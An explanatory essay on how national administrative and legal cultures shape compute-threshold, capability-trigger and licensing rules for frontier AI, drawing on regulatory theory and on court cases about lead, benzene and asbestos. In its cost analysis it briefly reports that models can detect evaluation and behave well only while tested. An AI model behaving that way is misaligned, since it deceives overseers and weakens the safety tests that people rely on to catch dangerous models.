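# Regulatory tolerance for uncertainty and the adoption of trigger-based AI safety rules

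## Rules that wait for harm and rules that act on a trigger

AI safety rules are laws, regulations and company commitments meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious damage, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Most of them concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. The rules differ in what developers must do and just as much in when the obligation starts. In some places it starts after someone has been harmed, in others when a model reaches a certain size or ability, and occasionally before the developer may release anything.

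One explanation for these differences is administrative culture, meaning the lasting habits by which a country's agencies, courts and legislatures decide what counts as enough evidence, who must supply it and how much discretion officials have. If this explanation is right, a country whose regulators routinely act on limited evidence should adopt early-acting AI rules more readily than one whose courts demand proof. The idea is plausible but easy to overstate, and testing it requires fairly precise terms.

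### When the duty begins

Under a demonstrated-harm rule, the state may act only after someone has shown harm, or a significant risk of it. Product recalls often work this way. A toaster stays on the shelves until the safety agency can show that it catches fire, and the maker has no extra duties before then.

A trigger-based rule creates duties as soon as a stated condition holds, whether or not harm has occurred. Building codes, for example, require sprinklers above a certain height without proof that a particular building will burn. For AI, the condition may be a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that testers look for in the model, or a compute threshold, which is a number of training operations used as a proxy for ability. These operations are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single elementary calculation. California's frontier AI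 law, SB 53, uses a compute threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's duties fall only on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Precautionary licensing goes further. The developer needs permission before developing or releasing the product, and must show that it is safe. Medicines are a familiar example. Doubt about safety counts against the developer, rather than in its favour as it would under a demonstrated-harm rule.

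The choice between waiting for harm and acting on a trigger matters most where evidence is patchy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, follows an international scientific review in separating AI risks by the strength of the evidence. The evidence of harm is established for scams, biased outputs and fake intimate images. For AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control, it was growing but still unclear. A rule that requires demonstrated harm can therefore cover scams now, but not biological attacks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues think policymakers need not accept that limit, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. The comparison is a little generous, because the physics of a bomb is far better understood than what a novice could do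 with a chatbot. But evidence can also catch up quickly, and hacking became a documented concern in about seventeen months. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) could report that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

### A five-step scale

A scale with five steps allows comparison between rules from different countries. It runs from the latest intervention to the earliest.

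| Step | Kind of rule | Everyday version | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liability after harm | A court makes the toaster company pay for the fire | A court makes a developer pay for damage its model did |
| 2 | Duties once significant risk is shown | An agency proves the toaster overheats, then orders a redesign | An agency proves a model can run cyberattacks, then orders a fix |
| 3 | Disclosure set off by a trigger | A warehouse holding more than a set amount of fuel must tell the fire service | A developer above a compute threshold must publish its safety plan |
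| 4 | Safeguards set off by a trigger | A tall building must have sprinklers | A model that shows a dangerous ability must have tighter security |
| 5 | Permission before release | A drug company must win approval | A developer must win approval |

The steps show only order, so the gap between steps 3 and 4 may not equal the gap between steps 1 and 2. A higher step is not always stricter, because ruinous damages at step 1 may frighten a company more than having to file a form at step 3. Many laws also contain duties at several steps, and each duty is placed on the scale separately.

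Each rule is also marked as binding or voluntary, and by whether its step describes the rule as written or as practised. The AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky proposed if-then commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and release or development waits until they are". Such a commitment is step 4 in content, but when a company merely promises it, it is voluntary and no court will enforce it. A licensing statute is step 5 as written, but closer to step 3 in practice if the agency approves every application within a day. Practice can also be stricter than the written rule, as when officials with no formal power to block a release make it known that they expect to see the model first.

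### Two meanings of "tolerance for uncertainty"

People use "tolerance for uncertainty" to describe two dispositions that lead to opposite policies. Suppose two officials read the same file on a new model. The tests are suggestive, the experts disagree, and no one has yet come to harm. One official is comfortable acting on incomplete evidence and imposes safeguards, while the other is comfortable living with a risk that nobody has measured and does nothing.

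This comparison of countries uses "tolerance for uncertainty" only in the first sense, a regulator's readiness to impose duties before the evidence of harm is settled. High tolerance in this sense goes with steps 3 to 5, while readiness to leave an uncertain risk alone goes with steps 1 and 2.

A public that dislikes ambiguity might want the state to restrict a poorly understood danger. It might equally want officials to wait for the facts, because a duty imposed without proof is also a source of ambiguity. A theory that tries to predict a country's rules from its character therefore has to specify which kind of unease it means. Otherwise it can explain either outcome after the fact but can't predict which will occur.

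### What the errors cost

Singer and colleagues say regulators face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench policies that do not work and acting too late may leave society exposed.

Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous and will cause 1,000 units of harm unless its developer installs safeguards. Safeguards cost 5 units per model and prevent all of the harm, so installing them is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If no one can tell which models are dangerous, each has a 1% chance of causing harm, and safeguarding every model is worthwhile.

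Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous and 990 are safe, the test flags 8 dangerous models and 198 safe ones, 206 in all. A flagged model's chance of causing harm is therefore 8/206, or about 3.9%, well above the 0.5% threshold. Of the 794 unflagged models, 2 are dangerous, a chance of about 0.25%, which is below the threshold. Safeguards are therefore justified for the flagged models but not for the rest.

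If licensing requires safeguards for all models, it costs every developer 5 units. A trigger tied to the test burdens about 21% of models and lets two of the ten dangerous models through. A demonstrated-harm rule burdens nobody in advance and lets all ten through. Counting both safeguards and harm, the average cost per model is 5 units under licensing, 3.03 under the trigger and 10 under the demonstrated-harm rule.

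That ranking depends on the assumption that 1% of models are dangerous. If the share is *p*, the average cost is 1,000*p* for waiting, 5 for licensing and 1 + 203*p* for the trigger.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Demonstrated-harm rule | Trigger | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **1.0** | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 10.0 | **3.0** | 5.0 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 11.2 | **5.0** |

Waiting costs least when *p* is below about 0.13%, and licensing costs least when it is above about 2%. In between, triggers cost least, but only if the test catches enough dangerous models. At the original *p* of 1%, licensing would cost less than triggers if the test caught fewer than about 60% of them. AI tests could fall short of that because models can often detect that they are being evaluated, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and a model that behaves well only during the test lowers the catch rate.

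The table assumes that nobody learns from a disaster, which makes demonstrated-harm rules look more costly. If the first disaster leads the state to require safeguards for every later model, the average cost at 1% falls from 10 units to roughly 5.5. Liability can also encourage precautions before any harm occurs, because a developer that expects to pay the 1,000 units, and knows its own model better than any official does, has reason to spend the 5 units on safeguards without being ordered to. Both defences assume that society can absorb the first harm and the company can pay for it, which is true of a faulty toaster but not of an engineered epidemic.

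The example also leaves out the costs of testing and delay. If testing cost more than about 2 units per model, the trigger would lose its advantage over licensing at 1%. If approval took a year, licensing would cost far more than 5 units.

Officials don't know *p*. On the hacking, biological and loss-of-control risks, Bommasani and colleagues found some experts putting large-scale harm decades away and others within months. Suppose an official thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. At the average of 2.55%, licensing has the lowest expected loss, at 5 units against about 6.2 for the trigger and 25.5 for waiting. But a legal system that requires proof of significant risk may not let the official act on that average. Learning the true figure first would also reduce the expected loss from 5 units to 3, because if *p* proved to be 0.1%, the official could wait, with an expected loss of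 only 1 unit. This is the best argument for step 3. Singer and colleagues similarly describe SB 53 as a law that aims to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy.

### Proxies, and where to draw the line

Regulators would like duties to depend on a model's risk, but they can't measure that risk directly, so the law uses a proxy, something measurable that tends to rise and fall with it. Bommasani and colleagues list examples from other fields: American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision, and industrial plants need an air permit once they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union come under extra scrutiny.

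Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest case for using compute as a trigger. Compute tracks capability, because models trained with more of it tend to predict text better and do more. It is easy to calculate, and a developer cannot easily cut it without getting a weaker model. Companies that rent out computing power can check it without seeing the model's inner workings. It also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. At their figure of 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week for one Nvidia A100 chip, 10²⁶ operations would take some 10,000 chips running at full speed for a year.

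Timing may be the strongest reason to use compute as the trigger. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, while capability shows only in a finished model and social impact only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that such late measures are awkward for duties that apply early. A company can hardly take special care over its training data if it learns only after release that the rule covered it.

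The weakness of a compute trigger is that compute is only indirectly related to risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and the noise at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Risk also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself, which compute doesn't measure.

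Risk rises gradually, but a threshold divides models into two groups. If the threshold is 10²⁶, all of the duties apply to a model at 1.01 × 10²⁶ and none apply to one at 0.99 × 10²⁶, though the two may be nearly identical. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones. In the worked example, each extra dangerous model caught saves 995 units and each false alarm loses 5, so lowering the threshold would be worthwhile as long as it added fewer than 199 false alarms per extra dangerous model caught. If the harm were smaller or the safeguards more expensive, the threshold should be higher.

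The right compute threshold also changes over time. Better algorithms allow more capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips bring smaller firms above it, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and by late 2026 it had weakened considerably. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected that this would raise costs for smaller developers and favour richer ones, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed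 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. His objection is strong against a threshold based on compute alone but much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which concerns large developers' models.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on another proxy, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike raw compute, loss reflects better algorithms. But a limit on pretraining loss would miss abilities gained in the second stage, when developers train the model to write code and solve problems.

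The common proposal in this literature is to use compute first, to identify the models that need a closer look, and then capability tests, to determine which safeguards those models need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations accordingly creates only a presumption of risk. Combining the two measures keeps the cheap early warning and targets the costly duties better, but it delays the decision about safeguards until after training, when the model already exists and someone could steal it.

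## What theories of administrative culture predict

Long before frontier AI, governments had to decide whether to restrict pesticides, food additives and factory smoke before anyone had proved them harmful, and some were much more willing to do so than others. Since the 1980s, political scientists and legal scholars have offered several cultural explanations for this difference. These scholars disagree about which of a country's habits matter, so their explanations have different implications for AI regulation.

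### National styles

*Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Sheila Jasanoff with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen, compared how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated hazardous substances. It tested an expectation many people held in the 1970s, that rich democracies would regulate these substances alike because they relied on the same science. Looking back on this first generation of research in *Epistemic Subsidiarity* (2013), Jasanoff reports that the same science had not produced the same assessments of risk. The adversarial American process examined evidence more closely than Europe's cooperative one and often led to earlier regulation, though not necessarily to stricter rules.

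American agencies were then working under statutes that required them to act before harm occurred. *Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes how the agencies assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe, that risk fell linearly from the high doses tested to lower ones, and that humans responded like the most sensitive test animals. Each assumption erred on the side of caution where evidence was missing, and industry attacked them as scientifically untenable.

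David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared environmental policy in Britain and the United States. British officials negotiated with firms case by case, while Americans wrote detailed rules and fought over them in court. Accounts differ on whether the American rules were also more stringent. Melnick (1986), in *Exceptional Regulation*, counted Vogel's book among recent studies that found American policy more stringent than Western Europe's. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, writes that comparisons from that period found different procedures but similar stringency.

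For AI, *Controlling Chemicals* implies that the United States will act on contested evidence before Europe does, and that Americans will argue openly over the technical case for each threshold. The prediction about timing would fail if the European Union adopted binding triggers while the United States was still debating them. Vogel's 1986 book implies that Britain will rely on negotiated understandings with developers, and the United States on written duties backed by penalties. A detailed British statute with fines would count against this prediction, as would an American system of voluntary agreements. Vogel later argued that the United States and Europe had swapped places on regulatory stringency, so the prediction about timing may have been out of date before frontier models existed.

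### Distrust, courts and official discretion

The political scientist Robert Kagan called the American way of carrying out policy and settling disputes "adversarial legalism". In *Regulatory Encounters*, Kagan and Axelrad classify it as one of four such ways, which differ in how formal the process is and in whether officials or the disputing parties drive it.

| Mode | Who drives it | What it might look like for AI |
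|---|---|---|
| Expert or political judgment | Officials, informally | Senior officials decide, after consultation, which models need safeguards |
| Bureaucratic legalism | Officials, formally | One agency applies a published threshold to every developer |
| Negotiation or mediation | The parties, informally | A developer and a regulator agree on a set of tests |
| Adversarial legalism | The parties, formally | Developers, states and advocacy groups fight over a detailed statute in court |

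Kagan attributes adversarial legalism to a distrust of both government and business. When Congress expanded regulation between 1964 and 1972, reformers feared that industry would capture the new agencies, and companies feared hostile bureaucrats. Congress satisfied both groups by writing detailed duties and deadlines, dividing authority among many bodies and letting citizens sue. The resulting habits differ greatly from Europe's, as asbestos litigation shows. Dutch workers had five to ten times the American rate of asbestos disease in the 1970s and 1980s, yet they brought fewer than ten injury suits between 1981 and 1991, because a public fund compensated them. Americans had filed about 200,000 claims by 1992.

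Kagan and Axelrad's ten case studies each cover a multinational company doing the same business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. Dealing with American law generally took the companies more time and money, often without better protection for the public. The finding about public protection deserves some caution because much of the evidence came from company officials, who can see legal costs more easily than the accidents that the law prevented.

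This theory predicts that American AI duties will be detailed, scattered among federal and state bodies, and enforceable by lawsuit. It also predicts that legislators who distrust officials will prefer a number, such as a compute threshold, to an official's opinion that a model is dangerous. An American law that gave one agency wide discretion and let nobody else sue would count against the theory, as would frequent litigation by developers in Europe, where Kagan already saw some signs of American habits spreading. The theory does not predict where a country falls on the five-step scale. The same legal culture produced asbestos suits, which belong at step 1, and many environmental statutes that required precautions in advance.

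Kagan argues that a long-standing distrust of concentrated power shaped America's divided political institutions, and that this distrust and those institutions together produced adversarial legalism. Morag-Levine (2014), in *The History of Precaution*, gives more weight to legal tradition, particularly a nineteenth-century dispute over who decides that a danger is real. The common law of nuisance left that decision to the courts, and anyone who wanted to shut a foul-smelling workshop had to prove that it did harm. Officials made the decision under the Continental model, then known as "police" (an old term for general public administration), and could act on suspicion. When Parliament created boards of health in 1848, doctors still disagreed about whether and how filth caused disease. The barrister Joshua Toulmin Smith attacked the boards as an import from the "foreign centralized system of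 Police".

Morag-Levine argues that American law kept more of the nuisance model than British law did, because British reformers such as Jeremy Bentham borrowed heavily from the Continent and British judges could not strike down an act of Parliament. This helps explain why two common-law countries regulate so differently, which had led other scholars to discount legal tradition altogether.

Her argument concerns what she calls permissive precaution, the legal authority to regulate before scientists agree. She separates it from prescriptive precaution, which urges regulators to act early and strictly. Most comparisons measure how early and how strictly governments acted, so in her view they miss the disagreement over authority that has divided Europe and the United States.

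Some of her historical evidence fits the theory only loosely. Finland, Denmark, France, Switzerland and Britain had all banned white phosphorus matches before Congress imposed a prohibitive tax on them in 1912. But the link between white phosphorus and a disfiguring jaw disease among match workers was well known by then, so the episode shows that the United States was slow to act on a proven harm, which is different from being reluctant to act under uncertainty.

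For AI, Morag-Levine's theory predicts that Continental legal systems, and the European Union whose law they shaped, will authorise officials to impose safeguards on a model that has not been proven dangerous. It predicts that American law will limit regulators to disclosure or make them show a significant risk, with Britain somewhere in between. It would count against the theory if an American regulator gained broad power to stop releases on suspicion and the courts upheld that power, or if civil-law countries withheld such power. A European agency that had the power and never used it would not be a counterexample, because the theory covers only the authority to act.

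National defence complicates this test. The common law left war and defence to the Crown, so Morag-Levine sees nothing surprising in early American action against terrorism. An order to delay a frontier AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon restricts a company's product, as a factory rule does, but it also serves defence. Unless someone decides beforehand which category applies, the theory would fit American caution and American boldness equally well. A workable rule is to classify each order by the legal power behind it, counting orders under health, safety or consumer law as tests of the theory and excluding those under defence powers.

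Elizabeth Fisher, an Oxford law professor, finds that the disagreement over discretion occurs within legal systems as well as between them. In *Risk Regulation and Administrative Constitutionalism*, she examines disputes about risk in Britain, the United States, Australia, the European Union and the World Trade Organization, and concludes that they were largely disputes about what makes unelected officials legitimate. She distinguishes two answers. In the rational-instrumental model, officials carry out the legislature's instructions, and scientific methods, public participation and judicial review keep their discretion small. In the deliberative-constitutive model, the legislature sets up an agency to use its judgment, and the agency earns its legitimacy through expertise, deliberation and published reasons.

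Legislators who hold the rational-instrumental view can be expected to write triggers as fixed numbers, with little room for officials to add or exempt models. Those who hold the deliberative-constitutive view can be expected to let an agency designate models and revise the threshold. The choice matters because compute thresholds go out of date. In *The Enlightenment of Administrative Law*, Shapiro, Fisher and Wagner (2012) note that important and controversial American rules usually take five years or more to make, and attribute the delay to the effort to remove discretion by adding procedures. A threshold that officials could amend only at that speed would lag far behind the models.

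However, an analyst could make the prediction fit an AI law by picking whichever model suits it, since Shapiro and colleagues find both models competing in American administration since the 1880s. To test the prediction properly, an analyst would have to use other evidence, such as how courts and legislatures treat environmental agencies, to determine which model dominates before looking at the AI law.

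### Whose knowledge counts

A legal power to act is of little use if the public doesn't believe the officials who exercise it. Jasanoff uses the term "civic epistemologies" for a public's accepted ways of testing the knowledge the state acts on. In the United States, interested parties present competing evidence and attack each other's evidence, and an expert's authority depends on professional standing and apparent neutrality. The British give more weight to an expert's personal qualities, especially a record of public service. Germans trust a committee that represents the relevant viewpoints, and legislation often specifies who sits on it.

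Climate policy is the clearest example. Jasanoff (2011) recounts in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* that Germany set up a parliamentary commission of scientists and politicians in 1987. The commission endorsed the finding that humans were warming the planet and recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 30%, which the cabinet reduced to 25%. Hardly anyone in German politics disputed the science, while opponents in the United States attacked it for years. Jasanoff doubts that oil-company lobbying can explain the difference, since multinationals spread their message everywhere. Her point is fair but not decisive, because lobbying may achieve more in a country with expensive elections.

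Applied to AI, the theory predicts how each country will decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Americans would be expected to want published tests that rival experts can repeat and dispute. Britain would rely on a small group of respected specialists with room for judgment, and Germany on a committee representing industry, science and civil society. The prediction would be wrong if Britain adopted a purely numerical trigger, or if Germany left the decision to a few government engineers.

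*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) makes the bolder claim that public responses to biotechnology reflect coherent political cultures and do not vary unpredictably between issues. If that holds beyond biotechnology, a country's record on chemicals and modified crops should predict its AI rules. Jasanoff's discussion of abortion suggests a limit. As the law then stood, Britain, Germany and the United States all allowed many early abortions, but Britain left the decision to doctors, Germany made exceptions to a criminal prohibition, and the United States recognised a constitutional right. Culture can evidently change a country's reasons while leaving the practical result much the same. Two countries might likewise reach step 4 on AI for different reasons, which a comparison of steps alone would miss.

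### Uncertainty avoidance

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede studied culture using questionnaires that IBM gave its employees in dozens of countries around 1970. He built a national score for uncertainty avoidance from three questions, which asked how often employees felt nervous or tense at work, whether they thought company rules should never be broken, and how long they expected to stay with the company. More stress, more attachment to rules and longer intended stays all raised a country's score. None of the questions concerned government, science or technology.

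Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* is a later version of the questionnaire, free for research. Four of its questions, each with a five-point answer scale, make up the index:

UAI = 40 × (health − nervousness) + 25 × (manager − rules) + constant

Each word in the formula stands for a country's average answer.

- Health runs from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor).
- Nervousness runs from 1 (always nervous or tense) to 5 (never).
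- Manager runs from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) with the statement that a good manager need not have a precise answer to every question from staff.
- Rules uses the same scale for the statement that employees should not break an organisation's rules even when they think it would help the organisation.

The constant moves every country's score by the same amount, so researchers can fit the scores to a convenient range.

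The formula combines stress and respect for rules, which are different things. If a country's average answer on nervousness moved half a point towards "always", its score would rise by 20 points, even if nobody there had changed their mind about rules. A later cross-national project called GLOBE also measures "uncertainty avoidance" but captures a different part of it, and research using the two measures has reached contradictory conclusions. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2020) notes that recent studies had exposed serious issues with the uncertainty avoidance dimension in particular. A slightly stronger word for "nervous" in a translated survey could also shift a whole country's result, and Hofstede's website publishes volunteers' translations without checking them.

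Even a perfectly accurate score of a population's tolerance for uncertainty would not describe its agencies. Public unease reaches regulators only through elections, legislation, budgets and courts, and the officials who draft thresholds are not typical of the public. Jasanoff points out, for example, that European governments often supported imports of genetically modified crops while much of the public resisted them. A survey of citizens would have been a poor guide to what those governments wanted, but a better guide to the resistance they met.

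A high score also supports opposite predictions about AI, since people who dislike ambiguity may favour either early restriction or waiting. Anxious voters might want step 5, or they might object to an open-ended trigger, such as a duty that begins when a model shows "serious" capabilities. A developer could not know in advance whether the duty applied, and officials could change their minds about what counts as serious. Such voters might prefer a fixed compute threshold, or no trigger at all.

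A fair test therefore needs two predictions, judged separately so that success on one does not offset failure on the other. The first is that higher-scoring countries choose higher steps. The second is that they choose numerical triggers over triggers that depend on official judgment.

### Explanations that do without culture

Culture also has to explain regulatory differences better than simpler factors do. According to Morag-Levine's summary, Vogel's later work considered differences in actual risk, economic interests, political systems and culture, and rejected each as the main cause of transatlantic differences. Vogel instead emphasised public pressure, party conflict and officials' criteria for handling uncertain evidence. For AI, five alternative explanations seem most plausible.

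| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry interests | Countries that are home to leading developers stay at steps 1 to 3, and countries that mostly use foreign models go higher | A home of leading developers is among the first to require safeguards |
| Party politics | Rules tighten or loosen when control of government changes | Rules survive a change of party largely intact |
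| Alarming events | New duties follow soon after a publicised incident or a startling model, and address the same danger | Major laws pass without such an event, or such events lead to nothing |
| National security | Early duties concentrate on weapons, hacking and foreign access, and security bodies have a large role | Consumer or data regulators lead, and everyday harms get equal attention |
| Copying | Later laws reuse earlier thresholds and definitions, even across legal traditions | Countries that know each other's laws still choose different triggers |

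The industry explanation is complicated by the fact that developers want different things. A large developer may welcome a threshold that burdens its rivals. Anthropic, for instance, recommended a compute threshold. If both opposition and support from industry count as confirmation, the explanation predicts nothing. The prediction in the table therefore assumes that leading developers, taken together, resist binding safeguards.

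Sweden shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of industry from those of culture. Vogel attributed its strict chemical rules to strong public support and a relatively small chemical industry. Morag-Levine replies that Sweden prohibited the sale of arsenic in 1787 and was restricting toxic substances in 1906, long before the environmental politics of the 1960s. But a country with little chemical industry to protect could adopt such rules at little economic cost at any date, so this record is compatible with both explanations.

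Alarming events can change institutions that seem to be products of national culture. Kagan lists a recent, well-publicised catastrophe among the influences on how strictly agencies enforce their rules. Britain's "mad cow" crisis, in which a cattle disease spread to people, discredited the government's reliance on a narrow circle of trusted experts. The government abolished its agriculture ministry, created a Food Standards Agency and faced calls for more public involvement in technical decisions. Legal borrowing between countries blurs national differences more gradually. Wiener calls this "hybridization" and thinks American and European law borrow from each other so constantly that it is misleading to talk of two separate systems.

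Many facts about AI law will fit more than one explanation. Early binding triggers in the European Union would fit Morag-Levine's theory, but they would also fit the industry explanation if most of the affected developers were American. Suppose, with invented figures, that such triggers had an 80% chance under the cultural theory and a 70% chance under the industry explanation. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would be only 53% confident in the cultural theory after seeing the triggers adopted. If the chance under the industry explanation were 20%, that confidence would rise to 80%. The informative cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a civil-law country with large developers of its own, or a government that changes its AI rules while its courts and agencies stay the same.

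### Explaining everything afterwards

Critics raise the serious objection that people can fit cultural explanations to any outcome, attributing early regulation to a precautionary culture, late regulation to a culture that demands proof, and a reversal to a return to the country's true traditions. Wiener warns against building national stereotypes from a few prominent disputes, noting that the United States has been the more cautious side on fine-particle air pollution, youth violence and terrorism, among other risks.

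Vogel objects that a lasting tradition cannot by itself explain why American regulation was ahead of Europe's in the 1970s and behind it later. Morag-Levine answers that the 1970s were a brief departure from a much older pattern, and that appeals to common-law principles helped to end that departure. She may be right about the history, but no American rule could count as evidence against her theory if every early rule is a departure from the tradition and every late one is a return to it.

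Researchers should fix their predictions before looking at the results. For each prediction, they need to specify the countries, the period, and the step or legal feature it covers, and what result would prove it wrong. They should not credit a theory of legal authority for a prediction about strictness, or treat an unexpected rule as an exception just because it contradicts their prediction.

The theories have some protection against hindsight because they predate all frontier AI laws. But someone who knows how those laws turned out can still choose which passage of a 1986 book to treat as its prediction. So if *Controlling Chemicals* is wrong about who acts first, that must still count as a failed prediction, even if it is right about how Americans argue.

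## How much evidence courts require before a regulator may act

A company that objects to a safety rule can usually ask a court to cancel it, and the judges must then decide whether the regulator had enough evidence. Their rulings are the most direct record of how much uncertainty a legal system lets regulators act despite. American and European judges developed most of the doctrine in disputes over leaded petrol, benzene, asbestos and antibiotics in animal feed.

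### Leaded petrol

American refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923. By the 1970s nobody disputed that lead was poisonous in high doses, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food and old paint, and no one could tell which source the lead in their blood had come from. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore could not prove that petrol alone had made anyone ill. In 1973 it still ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the agency control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health", and the agency had concluded that lead posed a significant risk, especially to city children.

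Manufacturers argued that "endanger" required proof of actual harm. A three-judge appeal panel sided with them by two votes to one, in a ruling summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm may justify action as much as a large chance of lesser harm. Deciding how much risk was too much was a policy judgment, which the EPA had to explain to the court but did not have to prove correct.

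Wright contrasted this wording with another section of the same Act, which covered only pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health. He thought Congress required actual harm there, because listing a pollutant committed every state to an expensive clean-up programme. In 1977 Congress largely endorsed his approach by letting the EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

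### Benzene

Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its cancer policy didn't require any. The agency presumed that no level of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. It estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million and that 35,000 workers would benefit.

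In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against OSHA by five votes to four, though the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that before tightening an exposure limit, OSHA had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk. He reasoned that Congress had authorised only standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and that a safe workplace did not have to be free of risk. He would not assume, without a clear mandate from Congress, that the agency had the power to regulate industry without such a finding.

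He illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would plainly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist, but it could lean towards caution in interpreting the data if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion, so these passages carry less authority than their fame suggests.

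OSHA might have met the test by using its opponents' figures. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death per 2,000 workers, half the rate in Stevens's second example. But OSHA rejected the estimate and insisted that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. It later did the risk assessment and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so the missing finding delayed the limit by about nine years.

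The petrol and benzene rulings are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. The EPA had found a significant risk and explained why, whereas OSHA thought it did not need to make that finding. Both rulings therefore support step 2 on the five-step scale, where duties apply once significant risk is shown, and both accept much weaker evidence than documented deaths.

The benzene rule also contained a trigger, an "action level" that nobody challenged. Employers whose workplaces had benzene levels between 0.5 and 1 part per million had to take readings every quarter and offer medical examinations twice a year. Stevens wrote that OSHA could even require monitoring below whatever exposure limit it could justify, because the results would show whether the limit was too loose. A duty to collect information evidently needs less evidence than a duty to reduce exposure, which is encouraging for AI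 rules at step 3.

### Asbestos

Asbestos was already known to kill people when the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in 1989. The agency had more difficulty showing that the ban was the "least burdensome" adequate measure, as the Toxic Substances Control Act then required. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban, largely because the EPA had compared only the existing rules and a near-total ban. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The judges told the EPA to start with the least burdensome option and work upwards, estimating the costs and benefits of each. They also faulted it for ignoring the cancer risks of likely substitutes.

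The EPA expected the asbestos ban to save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. The cost per life varied widely between products. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for at least $128 million, or more than $40 million each. The agency replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, the last year its calculations covered, but the judges ruled that it could not use benefits it had chosen not to count to justify costs however high.

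Their complaint about pipe was reasonable. The demand to analyse every milder option is harder to defend, because the EPA had already spent ten years on the rule and each new calculation gives opponents something else to challenge. According to Rothschild (2024), the agency never again tried to ban a chemical under the Act as it then stood.

### Who interprets an unclear statute

In the petrol case, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "endanger". From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may treat the agency's view as informed advice.

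The change is limited. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) notes that courts still give agencies considerable leeway on facts and on matters within their discretion. Congress can also grant discretion expressly. Suppose a statute requires safeguards for "dangerous" models, and an agency applies the word to every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A court would once have asked whether that reading was reasonable, and would now ask whether it was the best one. If Congress had instead written "dangerous, as the agency defines by rule", the court would check that the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

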